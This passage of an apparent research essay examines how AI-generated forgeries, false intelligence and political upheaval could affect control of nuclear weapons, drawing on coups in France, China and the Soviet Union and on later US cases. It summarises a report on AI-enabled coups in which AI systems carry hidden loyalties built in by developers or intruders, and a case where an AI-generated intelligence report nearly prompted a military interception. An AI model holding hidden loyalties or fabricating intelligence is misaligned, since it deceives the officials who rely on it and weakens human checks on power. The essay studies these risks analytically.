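The results support the claim that people weigh mass death badly, but the experiment did not involve AI, and survey respondents don't have a president's responsibilities or advisers. Slovic and Lin argue separately that AI makes the problem worse because warnings, images and interpretations now reach officials faster than they can digest them. In their hypothetical example, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official treats the movement as a sign of possible preparations.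 A government that moved warheads away from rioters would give its rivals the same kind of true but ambiguous warning. Software that detects deepfakes would not help, because nothing in the warning would be fake.

Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations is more concerned with forgeries. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), an article in Foreign Affairs, says that American officials who receive a missile warning may check social media and foreign news as well as classified sources. A deepfake could lead them to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. The president may also see it before any analyst does. Dumbacher notes that Donald Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. Deceiving a president for even a few minutes could be disastrous, Dumbacher writes, because both American and Russian forces can launch as soon as they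 detect incoming missiles.

A fake video cannot make missiles appear on radar, however, so officials could check a forged attack against their warning sensors. Forgeries could do more harm earlier in a crisis, when officials are still guessing at a rival's plans and there is no launch to detect. Dumbacher suggests requiring future presidents to confer with congressional leaders before a first strike, or setting aside time for intelligence staff to verify the information behind the decision. The United States can wait because enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. A state with a small arsenal and a powerful enemy nearby would find this advice harder to follow.

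AI can produce false intelligence without anyone intending to deceive. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode for CNN. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to generate the report, and that the military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials found the mistake shortly before the operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

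It is far from certain that China would have gone to war over the ship, although Biddle's title implies it would have. Still, a false report written by a machine got past enough people to start a military operation. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, takes the case as evidence that leaving the final decision to a human offers less protection than many people hope. The case supports the argument about deceiving officials directly, since domestic unrest played no part in it.

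AI might also help officials avoid mistakes. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that it could improve how American warning systems process, verify and present information. Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning altogether, partly because there have been no real nuclear attacks since 1945 to train it on. The lack of training data is less of a problem when using AI to check a suspicious video, since engineers have plenty of real and fake videos. Lawrence Freedman and Heather Williams, whose work a later section discusses, doubt that disinformation influences governments much in a crisis.

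### How far a video should change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, helps to show when forgeries are dangerous. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

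Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that its unstable neighbor is preparing an attack. A video then appears of soldiers loading missiles. Before good fakes existed, such a video might have surfaced in 50 per cent of cases where a state was preparing an attack and in 1 per cent of cases where it was not. That is a likelihood ratio of 50, so the odds rise to 50 to 99, and the probability that the neighbor is preparing an attack rises to about 34 per cent.

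Now suppose forgers post an equally convincing video in 19 per cent of crises, whatever the neighbor's army is doing. A video, real or fake, will then appear in about 60 per cent of cases where an attack is coming and 20 per cent where it is not. The likelihood ratio falls to 3, and the odds of an attack become 3 to 99, a probability of only about 3 per cent.

If everyone understands how common fakes are, a video should cause far less alarm than it once did. The danger comes from people who have not adjusted. An official who still uses the old ratio will put the chance of attack at 34 per cent, more than eleven times too high. If the official saw two such videos and treated them as independent evidence, the estimate would rise to 96 per cent, even if one forger had made both.

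Upheaval makes both the error and its consequences worse, because a government watching a coup in a neighboring country has reason to be more suspicious before it sees any video.

| Chance of attack before the video | After the video, if fakes are rare (ratio 50) | After the video, if good fakes are common (ratio 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent, in a calm period | 34 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 10 per cent, during a coup | 85 per cent | 25 per cent |

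In the bottom row, even an official who has fully adjusted for fakes puts the chance of attack at one in four, mostly because the coup had already made an attack seem more likely.

Better evidence can make up for the loss of trust in video. If a government's own satellite then took a picture that was 20 times more likely to appear when an attack was coming than when none was, the 3 per cent in the top row would rise to about 38 per cent. Deepfakes should therefore do the least harm to governments with many independent sources, and more to those that depend on public reports. A coup can leave even a well-equipped government short of sources if its usual contacts have fled or stopped answering.

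### The liar's dividend

Adjusting for fakes also means discounting genuine evidence. In the example, the official who has learned to distrust videos gives a genuine one the same 3 per cent. Because everyone knows that fakes are common, a state that really was preparing an attack could call the footage fake and expect many people to believe it. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the advantage that liars gain in this way the liar's dividend.

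Rulers in a legitimacy crisis could dismiss real footage of ballot stuffing, or of soldiers firing on a crowd, as AI-generated. In survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (*The Liar's Dividend*, 2025) found that politicians could regain support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation when people had read about it, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so video may offer less protection against false denials now.

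Suspicion of deepfakes can also hurt a ruler who is telling the truth. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, spent months out of sight after a stroke and then appeared in a video address on New Year's Eve 2018. Some opponents suspected a deepfake, although forensic analysts later found no clear sign of one. A week after the broadcast, soldiers attempted a coup, and their leader cited the address as a reason to doubt that Bongo could govern. Bongo's illness had already raised that doubt, and the video may have added little. In a nuclear-armed state, people could similarly distrust a genuine broadcast in which the president says that the weapons are secure. Commanders might then wait for orders from someone else, and a rival state might disregard the president's reassurance.

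### Coups with fewer accomplices, and lost jobs

AI could also cause upheaval without deceiving anybody. A coup has usually needed many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside, so soldiers and officials can stop one by refusing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of those people.

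They are most concerned about AI systems loyal to a single leader, hidden loyalties that a developer or intruder builds into systems the government later uses, and small groups with exclusive access to AI that can plan strategy or break into computer networks. Their remedies include designing AI systems to obey the law whoever gives the orders, inspecting them for hidden loyalties, and spreading access across several institutions.

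A takeover by a few people using capable AI could increase or reduce the nuclear danger. It might end quickly, giving the army less time to split. But the officers who guard the warheads would probably have had no part in the plot and might not recognise the new ruler's authority. In every nuclear-armed state whose launch procedures outsiders can describe, launching a weapon still requires people, so these officers could still refuse orders even if other officials had lost that power.

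The argument depends on armed forces and ministries handing over a great deal of work to AI, including work that involves force. Governments can decide how much to hand over, and AI could also help loyal officials uncover a plot. But a leader who fears a coup has an obvious reason to replace soldiers with machines, and soldiers would then be less able to check the leader's abuse of power.

Job losses would add to the danger more slowly. If AI put large numbers of people out of work, those who lost income and status might turn against the government, which might struggle to compensate them with less tax revenue. Research on earlier automation suggests that such anger has political effects. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen found that American districts more exposed to industrial robots swung further towards Donald Trump in the 2016 election. However, changing one's vote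 is a peaceful outlet for anger, far short of mass unrest or mutiny. Job losses would more plausibly become dangerous in a state that already had a weak government and no trusted way to replace it.

### AI as a support for autocracy

AI may prevent unrest in authoritarian states. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared records of unrest in China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition technology. Places that had experienced unrest bought more of the technology afterward. To test whether the purchases worked, the researchers looked at days when the weather favored protest, since good weather draws people onto the streets regardless of policing. On those days, places that had bought more of the technology saw less unrest than would otherwise have been likely.

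This evidence is unusually direct because it measures what happened in a nuclear-armed state. But it covers only local unrest, and China already had a powerful police force and extensive censorship. Fewer protests also does not necessarily mean fewer grievances. A government that silences complaints may not notice how unpopular it has become until a crisis leads many people to protest at once.

Most dictators also face a greater threat from insiders than from crowds. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. Cameras in public squares offer little protection against generals plotting a coup. Surveillance of officers' messages and movements might offer more, but it would give great power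 to the few officials who run it, and they could join a plot.

If surveillance does make rulers more secure, the calculation in the previous section implies that it should weaken their motive to gamble in a foreign crisis. It would do so by making repression easier, and it might also keep an isolated personalist ruler in power longer, with the risks of bad judgment that McDermott describes.

### Steps the arguments assume

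Fabricated content can reach influential people, including presidents. Its effect on what people believe can be measured, and a later section covers the experiments on AI persuasion. The arguments mostly assume that altered beliefs then lead to deeper upheaval. The study of Chinese policing measured AI's effect on unrest in a nuclear-armed state and found that AI reduced it. Gabon had a coup attempt, but no deepfake was proven, and its president was already vulnerable.

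Crowds and soldiers acted on rumors long before anyone could forge a video, and people who already distrust their government may believe the worst of it without a forgery. To blame AI for a riot or mutiny, a researcher would have to show that ordinary rumors would not have caused it anyway, which writers on AI and upheaval tend to assume.

Lin's scenarios and Dumbacher's examples only assume that false information would change a nuclear decision. In the closest real case, that of the Chinese ship, false intelligence set a military operation in motion, but the operation was conventional and officials stopped it. Slovic and Lin have experimental evidence that people weigh nuclear deaths poorly, but no evidence that AI makes them do so more often. Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for a video in a crisis, or how quickly officials lower their estimate of it as fakes improve. If they adjust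 quickly, the main problem may become persuading them to believe a real warning.

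## Nuclear weapons during coups and state collapse, 1961 to 1991

Political upheaval disrupted the control of nuclear weapons in France, China and the Soviet Union long before deepfakes existed. In each country, officers or engineers who worked with the weapons had to choose a side. The volume edited by Sokolski and Tertrais gives the fullest comparison, covering these three countries and Pakistan. It draws on memoirs, interviews and a small number of official papers. Many of the witnesses had reputations to protect, and some spoke decades after the events.

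In the volume's introduction, Bruno Tertrais counts nine states that have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa but not Israel, and finds that four of them went through political crises that affected control of the weapons. The volume doesn't study the other five in the same way, so it can't show how much such crises add to the ordinary risk of mishandling.

### The French generals and the bomb in the Sahara

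On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. By morning they had the support of about 25,000 of the roughly 480,000 French troops in Algeria. At Reggan, a base in the Sahara about 1,000 miles to the south, soldiers and scientists were preparing France's fourth nuclear test.

General Jean Thiry was in charge of the test and answered to the defence ministry and the atomic energy commission in Paris. The colonel who ran the base at Reggan answered to Paris for the tests but to the army's Sahara command for local defence. On 23 April the head of the Sahara command joined the rebels, and his headquarters told all units in the region to obey Challe. Some of the troops at the base openly sympathised with the coup.

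Officials had recently postponed the test to 1 May because the device wasn't ready. On the first day of the coup, de Gaulle decided to bring it forward. Challe, who knew Thiry well, phoned to ask him not to explode his "little bomb" and, according to the physicist Yves Rocard, added, "keep it for us, it will always be useful." Thiry answered vaguely. Scientists at the base feared that the rebels would use the device to bargain with Paris and urged Thiry to go ahead. He set the test for dawn on 25 April. The official convoy to the test tower was heavily guarded but carried nothing, while an engineer drove the device's core across the desert in a Citroën 2CV.

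The device exploded at 6:05 a.m. with a yield of about one kiloton, though its designers had expected between 6 and 18. The engineer responsible for it blamed the low yield on heat and blowing sand, conditions that would normally have led Thiry to postpone the test. The four generals had given up at about two o'clock that morning, but nobody at Reggan knew.

Tertrais concludes that the rebels were never close to controlling the device. They hadn't planned the coup around it, and capturing the base would have meant flying in troops they needed in the coastal cities. They also couldn't have used it as a weapon, because technicians kept the core and the explosives in separate buildings, and the machinery for assembling them was in the test tower, some 50 kilometres away. The device would have been more useful to the rebels for blackmail, or as a symbol of their power.

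The people at Reggan had plenty of information, much of it contradictory. Bulletins at the base carried statements from both Algiers and Paris, and news reports gave the impression that most of northern Algeria had gone over to the rebels. Armoured units cheered the news of a possible coup in Paris, which never came. The rebels received conflicting reports too. The head of their radio station heard that the device was in a warehouse in the port of Algiers, and then that it had already left for the desert. But there is no sign that anybody forged an order. Thiry knew that the instructions from Paris and the call from Challe were both genuine, and he had to decide which to obey.

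Historians still disagree about why the test took place when it did. A 1968 article citing an unnamed French official claimed that France exploded the device to keep it from the rebels. Brian Jenkins, an expert on terrorism, later spoke to other former officials and concluded that this account was false. Tertrais takes a position in between. Three men close to de Gaulle recalled that he wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge, but Rocard wrote that the purpose was to leave no bomb at the site. Fear that the rebels would capture the device probably mattered more to the officers at Reggan than to de Gaulle.

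It is also unclear how seriously Thiry considered siding with Challe. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan believe he did consider it and that the fate of the device depended on his choice. Gregory Giles, a defence analyst, points out that Thiry may have delayed for less than a day and that the device may not have been ready any sooner. Whatever Thiry intended, the coup brought a nuclear explosion forward by six days.

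### Factions in China's weapons programme

Unlike the French president, who was trying to restore order, Mao Zedong encouraged disorder in China. He launched the Cultural Revolution in May 1966 and urged young radicals, the Red Guards, to attack supposed enemies of the revolution inside the Communist Party. By September, engineers at the 221 Factory in Qinghai province, a centre of nuclear weapons work, had split into rival factions.

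A separate military unit called 22 Base kept the warheads. According to Mark Stokes, it answered to a defence science commission, and the missile force had no control over the warheads in peacetime. This separation made it harder for a faction in either organisation to use a weapon.

In October 1966 the missile force launched a missile from Gansu province with a live 12-kiloton warhead. It flew over populated areas before exploding, as planned, in western Xinjiang. Nie Rongzhen, who led the weapons programme, later called the test "a somewhat risky assignment" and wrote that the consequences of a failure would have been "too ghastly to contemplate". Stokes connects the test with radical demands for faster progress and reports that some people thought nobody had authorised it, though Nie's use of the word "assignment" suggests that somebody had. Such a test did not require a revolution, since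 the Soviet Union had fired a missile with a live warhead over its own territory in 1956.

Threats to the weapons sites are better evidence that the upheaval endangered control of the weapons. In January 1967 Mao's nephew led a group from a military institute in Harbin that set out to occupy nuclear facilities, but Nie had them intercepted. The next month Wang Enmao, the military commander in Xinjiang, threatened to seize the Lop Nor test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. In Qinghai, radicals from the 221 Factory helped occupy the offices of the provincial newspaper. Soldiers retook the building on 23 February, killing 169 people.

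Premier Zhou Enlai put Qinghai under martial law on 5 March and sent the army to take over the factory. By June the programme was stable enough for China to test its first hydrogen bomb. In 1969, officers began moving the central warhead store to a mountainous county in Shaanxi province, far from the factory. Fear of unrest may explain the move, but so may fear of a Soviet attack, and surveyors had already listed the county as a possible site in 1958.

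The factions fought over information. They accused managers at the factory of "revisionism", a charge that could ruin a career whether or not it was true, and the leadership in Beijing authorised the army to take over newspapers and radio stations. However, Stokes describes no case in which a false report about a nuclear weapon affected a decision, and the most serious threats came from people who were open about what they wanted.

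The Lop Nor threat is one of several disputed details. Stokes writes that Wang threatened to take the site by force in February 1967. In the introduction to the same volume, Tertrais dates an "indirect threat" to around December 1966 and says only that the party boss of Xinjiang "is believed" to have made it. Wang may have been bargaining with Mao, or trying to protect the site from the Red Guards, more than planning to use it for himself.

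There is similar doubt about Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor. In October 1969 Lin put the army on higher alert against a possible Soviet attack, apparently without asking Mao, who was furious. Stokes writes that the idea of a rival taking control of nuclear weapons "may have been a disturbing prospect" for Mao. In a later chapter, Peter Feaver restates this more strongly, saying that Mao did see the order as a bid for the weapons, but the evidence in Stokes's chapter supports only the more cautious claim.

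### The Soviet Union, 1990 and 1991

The Soviet Union had far more warheads than China or France and kept them in many of its fifteen republics. In January 1990 the authorities lost control of the streets in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, where the nationalist Popular Front was seeking independence. A special directorate of the defence ministry guarded the nuclear warheads in the republic, most or all of which were for air defence.

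Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet diplomat, describes a confrontation at an airfield near the city as crews prepared to fly warheads to Russia. A crowd, mostly of women, children and old men, got through the fence and stood on the runway. Officers then heard that armed men were approaching in trucks or buses. The commander of the lead bomber ordered cannon fire into the concrete, starting near the aircraft and moving towards the crowd. The people scattered and the bombers took off.

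Sokov heard this from a participant who asked to remain anonymous, and a second source confirmed the outline. Other writers describe a gunfight at an air defence unit near Baku and a 24-hour battle at a naval base. These may have been separate attacks or different versions of the same one, and Sokov isn't sure the navy had nuclear weapons there. He also doesn't know who sent the warning about the armed men or whether it was accurate. The crews believed it and were ready to fire near civilians. The crowd blocking the runway was real, but a false warning about armed men could have had the same effect.

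After Baku, the government withdrew short-range nuclear weapons from almost all the republics. By spring 1991 they probably remained only in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The withdrawal put the warheads out of reach of most separatist movements, but the army carried it out so quickly that record-keeping suffered and some storage sites held more warheads than their safety limits allowed.

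The attempted coup of August 1991 threatened the command system. The coup's leaders included the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, the security service that protected President Mikhail Gorbachev and ran his communications. On the afternoon of 18 August they cut the telephone lines to Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea. He also lost the use of his Cheget, or launch console, for about 73 hours. Officers took it to Moscow on 19 August.

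Sokov believes the system was designed to keep working if an attack killed the president. If the president's console sent no signal for long enough during an alert, the consoles of the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff gained the power to authorise a launch. The plotters could create the same condition by cutting the president off. The arrangement meant to guarantee retaliation, the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, therefore helped them take control.

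On the morning of 19 August the coup leaders raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. A former submarine commander recalled that the Northern Fleet's missile submarines were ready to fire from their piers. According to a navigator whose story appeared on a blog twenty years later, staff of the directorate that guarded the warheads loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft at a base near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet far east, and the crews received envelopes with codes and targets. The air force commander, Yevgeni Shaposhnikov, openly opposed the coup but couldn't prevent the alert, because the order had bypassed him. Sokov thinks the coup leaders raised the alert to warn the West not to interfere. They reduced it within hours.

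The coup leaders had little reason to start a nuclear war, since they were trying to save the Soviet state. The greater danger was that the United States would misread the alert. The coup collapsed after three days, but Giles asks what might have happened if Washington had raised its own alert in response and the struggle in Moscow had lasted longer.

A deliberate lie mattered more in this history than in the other two. The coup leaders announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and cut his telephone lines, which kept him from denying it. The lie was part of their attempt to take power, but it probably didn't cause the nuclear alert. The units at Khabarovsk acted on orders they received through military channels at about the time the announcement was televised. If the navigator's story is right, the directorate's staff would probably have loaded the weapons whether or not they believed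 that Gorbachev was ill.

Accounts conflict over who could have launched a weapon during the coup. Sokov is confident that the coup leaders could have ordered retaliation if the warning system had detected an attack, but doesn't know whether they could have ordered a first strike. Pauly and Sagan think it plausible that they could have, because another historian reports that the Soviet leader had the power to order one. They also suggest that officers opposed to the coup could cancel its leaders' orders, but Sokov identifies their example, General Valentin Varennikov, as one of those leaders. According to Tertrais, the heads of the three strategic services agreed to cut the plotters off from the command system, and the commander of the missile forces visibly lowered the alert of the mobile missiles to reassure Washington. Another writer thinks those missiles returned to base so that officers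 could watch their crews.

The failed coup hastened the end of the Soviet Union, which put command of its nuclear weapons in doubt. By October, foreign ministry experts doubted that Moscow could still bring weapons home from the other republics without their consent. When Gorbachev resigned in December, he passed his nuclear console to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia. Officers outside Russia had sworn loyalty to the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. The new states set up a joint command under Shaposhnikov that reported to all their leaders and so, in Sokov's view, to nobody. Yeltsin was supposed to consult the presidents of the three other republics with nuclear weapons before using any, but they had no means of stopping him.

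A misdirected cable made the distrust worse. In early 1992 Shaposhnikov ordered troops in Russia to swear loyalty to Russia, and the cable also went to units in Ukraine, supposedly by accident. Ukraine's president soon claimed administrative command of the strategic forces on its territory, possibly in response. The cable was genuine, so a check for forgeries would not have stopped it. The later section on proliferation explains how Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited.

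### Why control held

Locks, removal and loyalty all helped to keep the weapons out of the wrong hands, but each had limits. Pauly and Sagan stress that even the best code lock only delays someone who has stolen a weapon, and they don't know whether the warheads at Baku had effective locks. At Reggan the assembly machinery in the tower worked like a lock, though its designers may have put it there only for convenience. Locks are little help against a coup from the top, because the plotters may control the codes. The plotters of August 1991 included the minister entitled to one of the three launch consoles.

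Moving nuclear weapons out of a troubled region protects them once they arrive, but on the way they have fewer guards and barriers around them than in a bunker. It is safest to move them before unrest begins, though a government may be reluctant then to admit that it expects any. A hurried move can also leave officials unsure of what they have. Russia apparently didn't check the weapons withdrawn in 1992 against its records until 1996, when Alexander Lebed, a retired general who was briefly secretary of the Security Council, set up an inquiry. Lebed said the inquiry had failed to find dozens of portable devices, but its head later said it had matched the records to the weapons.

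Sokov considers the commitment of the officers who guard the weapons the strongest defence. The staff at Reggan leaned towards de Gaulle partly because the nuclear programme was their life's work and he supported it. Soviet guards kept doing their jobs while much of the state was failing. Loyalty protected the weapons as long as officers agreed on who was in charge, but it could have divided the arsenal between rival leaders if they had disagreed.

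Pauly and Sagan suggest three questions for judging any close call: how close it came to disaster, whether safeguards or luck prevented that disaster, and what the organisation changed afterward. The first is often impossible to answer, but the volume contains some evidence on the other two.

| Episode | What helped to keep control | Planned or improvised? | What changed afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
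| Algeria, 1961 | Thiry obeyed Paris; the device needed its test tower | Mostly improvised | De Gaulle won direct election of the president, partly to justify sole authority over nuclear weapons |
| China, 1966–69 | Martial law; separate custody of warheads | Separate custody came first; martial law was a response | The army centralised storage and kept warheads apart from missiles |
| Baku, 1990 | Warning fire and an airlift | Improvised | Moscow withdrew warheads from most republics |
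| Moscow, 1991 | Senior officers resisted; the coup collapsed | Improvised | New agencies took over the president's protection and communications |

Governments learned something from each episode, but they tended to fix only the problem it had exposed. After the 1991 coup, no single agency controlled both the president's bodyguards and his telephones. But the military still held the other two consoles, and the government ignored a proposal to give one of them to the prime minister.

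Feaver uses the histories to test both sides of an old debate about proliferation. Optimists expect new nuclear powers to develop careful procedures, and expect most near misses to look less alarming on closer study. Pessimists reply that equipment is only as good as the procedures for using it, which are only as good as the people who follow them. Feaver finds that the French and Soviet cases favor the pessimists on balance, while the Chinese case is more evenly divided. In France, for instance, de Gaulle kept his authority and local officers carried out his order, as an optimist would expect, but they improvised the transport and went ahead in bad weather.

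Feaver also notes that in every case control of the weapons became a sign of who governed the country. He suggests that outside powers might declare that nobody can claim to rule a nuclear-armed state without keeping its weapons secure, which would give each side in a power struggle a reason to protect them. He then raises the serious objection that in August 1991 such a policy would have favoured recognising the coup leaders. It might also encourage future plotters to seize the weapons first.

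Giles draws ten lessons, several of them about communication. One is that leaders should give the people guarding weapons explicit orders early in a crisis. In 1961 the French government sent the staff at Reggan no special instructions for keeping the device out of rebel hands, and they followed a faster version of their normal routine. Giles also warns that governments exaggerate how much control they have, to save face or to keep foreigners from interfering. A reassuring statement during a coup is therefore weak evidence that the weapons are safe, even if it does come from the government. He adds that rival leaders will compete for the loyalty of the officers in charge of the weapons, and that the army may not always be the best guardian.

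In the preface to the volume he edited with Tertrais, Henry Sokolski cautions against drawing firm advice from these cases. He argues that the circumstances differed so much, and the technical remedies were so specific to their time, that they would be of little direct use to another government. Outcomes also depended on what a few people intended, and those people may have had reasons to lie about it later. This is a good argument against copying de Gaulle's solution or Moscow's, but it does less to weaken the general finding that safeguards depend on agreement about who is in charge, since disputes over this arose under three very different governments.

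In *Beyond Crises*, the volume's closing chapter, Bunn adds that nobody knows in detail how close most of these cases came to a loss of control. He also thinks complacency is a bigger cause of poor nuclear security than political turmoil. The confirmed thefts have been of nuclear material, not weapons, and none took place in the middle of a political crisis. In 2007, with no political upheaval, an American bomber flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the United States because nobody had noticed that the warheads were still attached.

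### Prudence or luck

Scholars who agree on most of the facts of past close calls still disagree about how reassuring they are. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents since 1945 and concluded that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, acted responsibly and that the incidents had not come very close to catastrophe. The historian Francis Gavin is similarly sceptical. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), he points to the many crises and wars involving nuclear-armed states since 1945 in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, and suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban Missile Crisis.

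Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po, thinks this view gives too much credit to human control. His 2017 article, *The unbearable lightness of luck*, warns that overconfidence in the ability to manage nuclear crises is dangerous, because people who believe they were in control see less need to change anything. His *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020) adds that military and political leaders have long acknowledged the part luck played, while scholars have failed to account for it. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a Chatham House report he co-wrote, found that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying their instructions.

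RJISSF's *Roundtable 15 17* collects scholarly reviews of Pelopidas's book on French nuclear policy. In one of them, the sociologist Grégoire Mallard recommended the book to French readers but called its assumptions about method "debatable". Diplomats are still interested in close calls. The news agency IPS (2026) reported on an event about them at the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2026.

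Part of the disagreement is about what counts as luck. An officer who refuses a reckless order is being prudent, but the country is lucky if the same post could easily have been held by someone who would have obeyed. In 2013 Tertrais wrote that a few individuals, sometimes only one, had stood between the world and nuclear tragedy, and he named Thiry among them. He warned against relying on loyalty and cool heads alone. His later conclusion that leaders have mostly been prudent is compatible with that warning, since people can usually show good judgment even in a system that depends on it.

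The fact that no recorded close call led to a nuclear explosion is only partly reassuring, as are the decades without a nuclear war. If, for illustration, each of the 49 episodes in the 2017 review had carried an independent 2 per cent risk of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all of them would still have been about 37 per cent. Three upheavals provide even less information, since the chance of getting through all three would be 51 per cent even if each carried a 20 per cent risk.

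Counting these incidents is less informative than examining what would have had to go differently in each. In Algeria, even if Thiry had sided with Challe, the rebels would have had only a device they couldn't use as a weapon, and their coup was about to fail, which fits Tertrais's view. In Moscow, a nuclear war would have required either coup leaders who wanted one or a serious misreading of the alert by the United States, which had good reason to be patient. The Chinese missile test had a smaller margin of safety, because a malfunction in flight could have killed many people however sensibly the leaders behaved. At Baku, if Sokov's witness is reliable, no one had planned for what happened, and the outcome depended on whether a frightened crowd ran from cannon fire before armed men arrived.

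## Nuclear-armed governments with contested leaders since 1974

A nuclear-armed state's government and military can keep functioning while people doubt that its leader is fit to give orders or will still be in office in a month. The important events in such cases are often private conversations, such as a minister's instruction or a general's phone call. Accounts of these conversations are hard to check because the only witnesses are the people who took part.

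### Nixon's last days

By August 1974, President Richard Nixon had lost nearly all his support in Congress over the Watergate scandal, and some officials worried about his state of mind. According to a story that soon reached the press, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the military not to act on unusual White House orders without checking with him. In a retelling on the website Coffee or Die, commanders were to check any nuclear launch order with Schlesinger or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Nobody has found a nuclear order from Nixon that such an instruction would have stopped.

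*The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, an article from the History News Network, rejects the story. It traces the reports to Schlesinger and finds no document or official to support them. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did send commanders a message on 8 August asking for greater vigilance. The next day Schlesinger sent one promising the department's full loyalty to the new president, Gerald Ford. General Bruce Palmer later called Schlesinger's message insulting, and Brown's predecessor, Thomas Moorer, thought it ridiculous.

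These objections are weaker than they look. Schlesinger is unlikely to have written down an instruction to second-guess the president, so the missing document proves little. Palmer and Moorer were complaining about the message of 9 August, not about a private instruction, and Moorer had already retired. Still, the story rests mainly on Schlesinger's own account, and it makes him look good. He may well have said something like this to Brown, but it is unclear whether he mentioned nuclear weapons or whether the warning reached an officer who could launch one.

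The handover is better documented. On 9 August, Ford sent Schlesinger a memorandum putting into effect emergency instructions for using nuclear weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The procedures dated from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, when they let some commanders fire if they could not reach the president. The journalist Garrett Graff wrote in 2017 that the "football" stayed at the White House when Nixon flew to California. Nixon left about two hours before Ford took the oath, so for part of that morning the man with the legal authority to launch lacked the usual equipment to do so.

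American nuclear forces had gone on alert ten months earlier, during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Kissinger, Schlesinger and other advisers raised the worldwide alert level late at night to warn the Soviet Union against sending troops to Egypt. Nixon, who was facing calls for impeachment, was apparently asleep. Reporters asked Kissinger the next day whether the alert was meant to distract from the scandal. Soviet leaders decided not to put their own forces on alert in response.

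### Milley's calls to Beijing

General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs under Donald Trump, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) about his part in a later crisis. In the autumn of 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared a US attack. On 30 October, at Defense Secretary Mark Esper's direction, Milley phoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and told him that no attack was coming. Eight people sat in on the call. Milley offered to discuss the intelligence only in a closed session, so the public cannot judge how worried China was or whether its forces had done anything unusual.

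The call took place four days before the presidential election, so Trump's refusal to accept defeat cannot explain China's alarm. In *Peril*, the book that revealed the calls, Bob Woodward and Robert Costa blame military exercises in the South China Sea and Trump's hostile language. Chinese officials may also have suspected that Trump wanted a foreign crisis because he was behind in the polls, but no Chinese account confirms this.

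Milley spoke to Li again on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the election. China had requested the call on 31 December, before the riot. Eleven people attended, and Milley told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about it shortly afterward. The two generals were using an established channel, as they had also spoken in December 2019 and April 2020, according to CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021).

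Later on 8 January, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi phoned Milley to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Milley replied that only the president could order a launch but that he "does not launch them alone". He also said there was no chance of an illegal, unauthorised or accidental launch. His answer did not fully address Pelosi's worry about Trump's judgement, because a rash order from the president could still be legal and authorised.

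Milley then gathered key staff to go over the launch procedures. He told senators that this was a short refresher and that he never tried to insert himself into the chain of command. In Woodward and Costa's account, Milley told officers to follow the procedure whatever anybody said, reminded them that he was part of it, and had each of them confirm that they understood. The accounts differ mostly over his purpose. One of Milley's memos quoted guidance that orders to senior commanders pass through the chairman "unless otherwise directed", which suggests that a president could have bypassed him.

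The calls caused more controversy than the meeting. Milley confirmed telling Li that he would probably phone before any American attack (Fox News, *Gen. Milley grilled over Woodward book claims during Senate testimony*). Some Republicans demanded his resignation and accused him of going around civilian leaders (The Washington Times, 2021). Milley told a House committee that he would never "tip off any enemy" about an actual plan (Task & Purpose, *Milley defends call to ‘very nervous’ Chinese officials*).

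Milley's account is unusually good evidence because he gave it in public and named people who could contradict him. It shows what American officials believed about China more clearly than it shows what China did. No public record shows that Chinese nuclear forces went on alert or that the first call calmed anyone. China's request for a second call could mean that its leaders were still worried or that they found the conversations useful.

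### The march on Moscow

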